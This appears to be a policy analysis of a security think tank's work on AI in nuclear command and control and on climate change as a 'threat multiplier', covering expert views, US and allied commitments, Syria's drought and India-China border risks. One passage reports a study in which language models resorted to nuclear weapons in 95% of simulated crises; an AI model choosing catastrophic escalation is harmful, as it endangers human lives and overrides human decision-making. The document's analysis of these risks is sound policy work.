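Baxter describes a slower version of the same problem. If years of relying on chatbots make analysts worse at noticing when an answer needs checking, the president will get a worse estimate in a crisis. This is a plausible case of converging risks, since nuclear weapons were already dangerous and AI could make a mistaken launch more likely. But the argument has several steps, and the one Baxter adds, a lasting loss of skill among security staff, has the least evidence.

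### What the Council says about AI and nuclear weapons

Papers from the Nolan Center on AI and nuclear stability are hard to find, so the best guide to the Council's thinking is a July 2025 interview with Mallory Stewart, now its chief executive. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, she treats the convergence of AI and nuclear weapons as inevitable. She lists three dangers: AI could make the decisions, be vulnerable to cyberattack, or hallucinate, which means stating false things as fact. But she thinks cutting AI off entirely "is also a problem." She recommends building in as much risk reduction and resilience as possible and continually re-evaluating as AI changes.

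Stewart doesn't think governments can simply copy nuclear arms control. Nuclear programs develop, she says, but the underlying capacity of the weapons doesn't evolve the way AI's does. She also worries that arms racing and the American turn away from regulation will make all of AI's problems worse. Her position is sensible, and few specialists would object to it, but it gives an official little help in deciding whether to approve a particular system, since "as much risk reduction as possible" could describe a maintenance program or an automated warning center.

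### Weighing each use separately

Lin, a Stanford scholar of cybersecurity, offers what Stewart's position lacks. He thinks that it makes no sense to be for or against AI in nuclear systems as a whole, and gives six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to check it against.
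- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences.

A use of AI is probably more sensible the more of these criteria it meets. Predicting which missile parts will soon fail does well on nearly all of them. Judging an incoming attack in real time does badly, because a mistake could be catastrophic, nobody has time to review the answer, and there is no record of real nuclear attacks to check it against. Lin also sees uses that would strengthen human control, such as flagging warning signs about people who work with nuclear weapons or recognizing them by their walk before letting them in.

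The method is weaker for uses that only look minor. A language model that summarizes foreign news has many commercial equivalents, and people can usually check its work, so it seems fairly safe on Lin's list. But if the summary influences how likely an attack appears during a crisis, the stakes are as high as those of the warning system itself, and as Shanahan says, nobody may know that AI was involved. Lin's conditions work best for systems that someone has deliberately proposed for the nuclear enterprise, and need something like Shanahan's disclosure rule to catch the rest.

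Counting how many of the six conditions a use of AI meets can also mislead, because one condition may matter more than the other five. Lin acknowledges that the conditions have no common scale, but he doesn't say that failing the first should rule out a use.

His later work comes closer to Baxter's concern. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Their warning is about judgment during the crisis itself, so it doesn't depend on whether AI has already eroded anyone's skills.

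### Is the fear overstated?

A June 2026 article in AI Frontiers makes a strong case that researchers worry about the wrong thing. It begins with a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The article argues that no government would let a model make that decision. There are no data from nuclear wars to train a model on, and adversaries could manipulate what it sees. Above all, leaders don't want to give up the most important decision they will ever face, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none that sought AI for nuclear decisions.

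The article is probably right about launch authority, but this is less of a rebuttal than it seems, because Lin also says that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. The harder question is whether AI will affect what leaders believe when they make the decision themselves. The AI Frontiers article argues that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But a president whose briefing rests on a mistaken AI summary would be applying his own judgment to bad information.

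Two of the three dangers that AI Frontiers considers realistic support the Council's concern about human judgment. One is miscalculation, including errors by military AI and overconfidence among leaders who don't understand it. The other is speed, since people decide badly when they have only a few minutes. The third danger is the AI arms race, which makes countries feel less secure the more they spend. The article disagrees with the Council about priorities. It favors regulating hypersonic weapons before restricting AI in nuclear command, because shorter warning times do harm with or without AI. That is a fair point, though governments could do both.

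It is unclear how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that AI was being integrated without the necessary safeguards. Shanahan and the Initiative may disagree partly because they count different things as part of a nuclear system. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

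Even people who want more AI in this field generally exclude the launch decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launches but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, Sarah Mineiro went further, arguing that AI suits almost every part of the command system but not automated weapons release, though she admitted exaggerating a little for the debate.

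### What governments have adopted

This agreement about launches also appears in government policy. Britain pledged in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI. That October, the US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend this promise beyond the order itself to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. But Lin points out that the scope of such promises is unclear. A fully automated chain that ends in a confident recommendation to the president would technically have a human in the loop, even though the president had no other basis for the decision.

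*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in November 2024. This wording is narrower than the American promise because it covers only the decision. AI Frontiers suggests that the two leaders agreed easily because neither would ever have considered giving up that control. In Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress also called for a human in the loop.

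There is no documented link between the Council and any of these commitments. Stewart was still in charge of arms control at the State Department when Biden and Xi met. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp have a better claim to have anticipated the statement, since they had argued for such a step in War on the Rocks earlier in 2024. They later called the statement valuable but only a beginning. Baxter's argument appeared after all of these commitments, so it can't have influenced them.

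Governments have not agreed on what human control requires in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because there are no shared definitions and no way to hold anyone to account. The original draft of a State Department declaration on military AI asked governments to maintain human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons, according to Shanahan. The Irregular Warfare Center says the declaration is still in force but gets little attention. It also relays a criticism that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan fails to address nuclear command.

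A stronger agreement would be hard to enforce. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a computer is running, and Lin thinks inspectors could be fooled too. He concludes that countries should rely on restraint in their own systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, yet concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation outside formal treaties. The two views are compatible if governments stick to modest steps that don't depend on inspecting anyone's code, such as explaining to one another how they check a warning.

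The Pentagon is moving away from Baxter's advice. Its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components," according to CNAS (2026). Baxter had asked officials to decide where AI doesn't belong before expanding its use, and warned against treating it like a flavor enhancer that improves anything it touches.

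## Climate change as a security threat

The Council's oldest argument is that climate change is a "threat multiplier," meaning that it makes other dangers worse. The Military Advisory Board of CNA, a defense research organization, coined the term in 2007 under the leadership of Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official. Goodman and Baudu (2023) recount the term's history in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, a briefer for the Center for Climate and Security. Goodman was by then a senior strategist at the Center, so the history is partly her own account.

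### What the term claims

Calling climate change a threat multiplier means that it can make existing dangers worse, which is a weaker claim than saying that it causes wars. Suppose a severe drought raises a country's risk of civil war by half. The yearly risk would rise from 4% to 6% in a fragile state, but only from 0.01% to 0.015% in a stable one. Even in the fragile state, two of every three wars that break out in drought years would have happened anyway, so nobody could tell whether drought was responsible for a particular war.

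In *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, Busby (2020) thinks the phrase was useful in 2007 because it let people link climate to security without seeming to believe that climate causes conflict by itself. But research has progressed since then, and he wants the field to move on. In *Beyond a "Threat Multiplier"*, Hegazi, Remling and colleagues (2022) object that the phrase emphasizes climate change, when social, economic and political conditions help determine whether a drought or flood leads to insecurity at all. Both criticisms are fair, because the phrase doesn't specify how much climate change adds to a threat or through what steps, so it could be applied to almost any crisis.

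### Syria

Syria, where civil war followed a severe drought, is the hardest test of the idea that climate change threatens security. Femia and Werrell (2012) wrote about the connection in *Syria*, less than a year after the uprising began. They described the unrest as most directly a reaction to a brutal regime and to the wave of protest that had started in Tunisia. But they thought analysts had overlooked the drought of 2006 to 2011, which affected up to 60% of Syria's land.

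In their account, climate change had helped dry out the Mediterranean coast and the Middle East, as a US government study had recently found. The Syrian government made the water shortage worse by subsidizing wheat and cotton, which need a lot of water, and by encouraging inefficient irrigation. Farmers turned to groundwater, and the number of wells rose from about 135,000 in 1999 to more than 213,000 in 2007. Nearly 75% of the most vulnerable farmers lost their entire crop, and herders in the northeast lost around 85% of their animals. Hundreds of thousands of people left for cities already strained by refugees from Iraq, where they competed with the urban poor for jobs and water. Those who stayed resented the government for giving them little help.

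The evidence for the drought and the migration is good, but the evidence that they contributed to the uprising is thin. Femia and Werrell admitted that this contribution was hard to study during the fighting, and concluded only that it "may not be insignificant." Their main example was Dara'a, a drought-stricken farming town that became the focal point of the early protests. But Dara'a is in the south, and the drought damage was worst in the northeast. A revolt in a farming town also fits an explanation based on rural anger better than one based on migrants crowding into cities.

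By 2013, Werrell and Femia were making the bolder claim that the connection between climate and conflict could be seen in Syria, according to CityLab (2013).

Later research didn't settle the matter. Scientific American's *Climate Change Hastened Syria's Civil War* quotes two of the scientists whose study linked the drought to the war. Richard Seager called a drought made worse by climate change "one important factor that initiated the social unraveling." Colin Kelley, who led the study, said more cautiously that severe droughts can contribute to civil unrest but not cause it. Marwa Daoudy, a scholar of international relations at Georgetown University, questions the whole chain from climate change to drought, poverty, displacement and revolt. She compares it to predictions of "water wars" in the 1990s, when some scholars expected scarcity to become the main cause of conflict between states.

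Syria's drought ruined many farmers, and bad policy made it worse, but it is still unproven that the drought made the war more likely. A good test would compare protests in Syrian districts that suffered more and less from the drought, or compare Syria with neighbors that had the same dry years. The cautious wording of 2012 still fits the evidence, but the evidence doesn't support using Syria as a leading example of climate change as a security threat.

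### The World Climate and Security Report

Large datasets test the idea of a threat multiplier better than one war does. *The World Climate and Security Report 2020* (Brock, Alex and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 60 quantitative studies, which found that each standard deviation toward hotter weather or more extreme rain raised the frequency of violence between individuals by 4% and of conflict between groups by 14%. The report also cites a finding that about 23% of conflict outbreaks in ethnically divided countries coincided with disasters such as heat waves or droughts. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, since some conflicts would begin during a drought by chance. The review supports the idea of a multiplier, but a 14% increase is far too small to explain a civil war.

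The Center administers the International Military Council on Climate and Security, a network of officers whose expert group writes the report. The group draws on four institutes: the Center, the Clingendael Institute and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies in the Netherlands, and the French Institute for International and Strategic Affairs. Tom Middendorp, a former Dutch chief of defense who chaired the network, presented the first edition at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020.

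Later editions of the *World Climate and Security Report* focused more on what armed forces should do. The 2022 edition came out as a series of papers. The first, the International Military Council on Climate and Security's *Decarbonized Defense* (2022), urged militaries to use less fossil fuel. In the 2024 edition, Conger, Havstrup and colleagues (2024) concluded that militaries could cut emissions more by changing what they buy than by doing their own research.

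*The World Climate and Security Report 2021* (Brock, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to compare countries' climate security risk, which it defines as the probability of a disaster multiplied by its potential impact. It scores about 140 countries from 0 to 100 for each hazard. The scores are relative, so India's 100 for the probability of river floods means that it ranks highest, not that a flood is certain. Many small island states are missing for lack of data, although some face the greatest danger. The method measures disasters and their damage, so it can't show whether a disaster leads to violence.

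### Asking the experts

The same edition includes a survey of 57 specialists in defense, intelligence, climate and national security, carried out in February and March 2021. Respondents rated each risk as low, moderate, high or catastrophic in 2021, 2031 and 2041. They generally considered the risks low to moderate at the time, but expected a majority to be high or catastrophic within ten years. Their five most pressing risks changed over time:

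| Rank | 2021 | 2031 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural disasters | Natural disasters | Extreme heat |
| 2 | Inequality | Changes in rain and snow | Changes in rain and snow |
| 3 | Biodiversity loss | Forced displacement | Sea level rise |
| 4 | Infectious diseases | Disruption of population centers | Disruption of population centers |
| 5 | Forced displacement | Infectious diseases | Disruption of the oceans |

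Respondents consistently rated instability within countries as more severe than instability between them. They also ranked threats to armed forces near the bottom of the ten categories at all three dates, although many of them were defense specialists.

A survey like this can show which climate risks worry specialists most, but not how likely those risks are. Many of the respondents belonged to the military network that published the results, so they were probably more worried than security experts in general. The survey also didn't define "high" risk by a fixed probability or level of damage, so nobody will be able to check in 2031 whether the forecast was right. The executive summary overstates the result by describing all the risks as severe to catastrophic by 2031, whereas the survey chapter reports only a majority of them as high to catastrophic.

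Kate Guy, who conducted the survey with a research intern, had also led the Center's "Security Threat Assessment" of February 2020. According to PreventionWeb's *A security threat assessment of global climate change*, that report's panel of security professionals judged that warming of 1 to 2°C above preindustrial temperatures by mid-century would pose "high" to "very high" threats, and that later warming of 2 to 4°C or more would pose "very high" to "catastrophic" ones. The panel expected serious effects in every region and called for net-zero emissions as soon as possible. Like the survey, the assessment relies on expert judgment, so it adds little independent support to the survey's findings.

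### India and China

In 2021, the Converging Risks Lab came closer to explaining how climate change could threaten security, in three studies with the Woodwell Climate Research Center, a scientific institute in Massachusetts. Two cover the Arctic and North Korea. The third, on India and China, published by the Woodwell Climate Research Center (2021), compares the projected climate of 2030 and 2040 with that of 2010 and examines how the changes would affect a border dispute between the two nuclear powers.

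A clash on the India-China border in June 2020 killed 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers, the first deaths there in 45 years, and both countries then sent tens of thousands of troops to the area. Much of the western border lies above 4,500 meters, where winter temperatures fall to between −30 and −40°C. The study projects substantial warming there by 2040. Milder weather would let both armies patrol more, making encounters between them more likely.

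In the east, the danger is that Indians might mistakenly blame China for a flood caused by heavy rain. The study projects more extreme July rain in the basin of the Brahmaputra, which flows from Tibet into India, and therefore more severe floods in the Indian state of Assam. As much as 65% of the basin's rain and snow falls in India and only 21% in China. But China had announced a giant hydroelectric dam 40 kilometers upstream of the border, partly to meet its climate goals, and the two countries had no agreement on managing the river.

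The rivalry between India and China is a real case of convergence, because it would exist without warming but would probably be a little less dangerous. The link through patrols is simpler than the one through floods, which depends on how Indians would react. The study gives no example of a flood that brought the two armies closer to fighting. Fleishman and Shidore's (2021) announcement of the study, *Melting Mountains, Mounting Tensions*, raised the possibility of nuclear escalation. But the study itself notes that neither country had made nuclear threats in the dispute, that both had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and that both kept warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft.

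The recommendations are for India and China to share river data, publish information about dams and build a joint warning system for natural disasters. If the main danger is that Indians mistake a natural flood for an attack, better data should reduce it.

### AI and climate security

The Council has published little on AI and climate security. No title in the Center for Climate and Security's list of publications, which runs to May 2025, mentions AI. Conger and colleagues briefly suggested that AI could help armed forces manage their energy use. In February 2026 the Center for Climate and Security held a webinar on climate change, AI and security, which covered how AI could strengthen or undermine energy systems.

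The Center has published more on disinformation, including a 2024 briefer on climate misinformation and a study of how people manipulate information about extreme weather in Florida. AI could make such manipulation cheaper, but the Center has not yet made that a major theme.

### Does the label invite a military answer?

If governments treat climate change as a security threat, they may respond with soldiers and border guards when the problem needs engineers and aid workers. They might also come to see people fleeing a drought as a threat.

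The Center for Climate and Security's main defense is that most of its remedies are civilian. Brock and colleagues recommended in 2021 that aid to fragile states go toward water, food and disaster preparedness. They also warned that disasters would overstretch armed forces, which is a reason to prevent disasters rather than rely on soldiers to clean up after them. Many governments already do rely on them. The Center counted 80 military deployments in 25 countries in response to climate hazards between June and October 2025.

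The Center told Britain's Home Office, which handles policing and immigration, that "the risk is not migration or migrants" but a failure to adapt to migration, and recommended more legal routes into the country. The Home Office then added climate security to its official risk register and told Parliament that the Center's recommendations had led to further initiatives. Such documented credit is hard to find in Washington. But the department also kept its plans to cut legal migration and strengthen the border. The Center's warning didn't cause those plans, which had other political origins, but it didn't soften them either.

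### Adoption and reversal in Washington

US officials described climate change as a security threat well before the Biden administration. Scientific American noted that the Defense Department was already calling it a threat multiplier when Kelley's study of Syria appeared. Congress went further in the defense authorization act for 2018, calling climate change a direct threat to national security and ordering a report on vulnerable military bases. President Trump signed the act during his first term.

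The Center published recommendations for the National Security Strategy in June 2021. President Biden released his strategy in October 2022, and in a briefer on it, the Center described climate change as a "top tier threat." The recommendations may have influenced the strategy, but Biden had already made climate change a national security priority. The phrase "threat multiplier" is not evidence of the Center's influence either, because CNA's board coined it before the Center existed.

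The reversal was much faster. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment for the first time in over a decade, according to Time (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said she had focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats" and didn't recall telling anyone to avoid the subject. *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2026) points out that the next assessment left it out too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the concern as "climate change crap." The Pentagon cut climate research and abandoned adaptation plans, according to e-mc2.gr's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight*.

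Gabbard's word "direct" points to a weakness in the Center's framing of climate change as a threat multiplier. A multiplier works indirectly, so an official who wants a list of direct threats can leave out climate change without disputing the science. Sikorsky (2025), in *From Hybrid Threats to Stability Multipliers*, an essay on the Center for Climate and Security's site, calls the model accurate but "politically convenient," because it reassured defense officials that they wouldn't have to take on new missions. She praises a State Department advisory board's study of how a typhoon could block reinforcements in a war over Taiwan, but thinks this kind of analysis is no longer enough.

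The Center for Climate and Security has since focused more on Europe and changed its language. In January 2026 it published a report for NATO that calls climate and food security "stability multipliers," which can make the alliance stronger or weaker depending on how governments handle them, according to the Planetary Security Initiative (2026). The new phrase may appeal to governments that worry more about supplies than about the climate, but it is even harder to test than the old one because it allows for effects in either direction. The International Military Council on Climate and Security has publicized a letter in which more than a dozen European and British defense leaders ask NATO to count clean energy investments toward its target for defense-related spending. For American readers, the Center has presented safe food shipping routes as a matter of national security.
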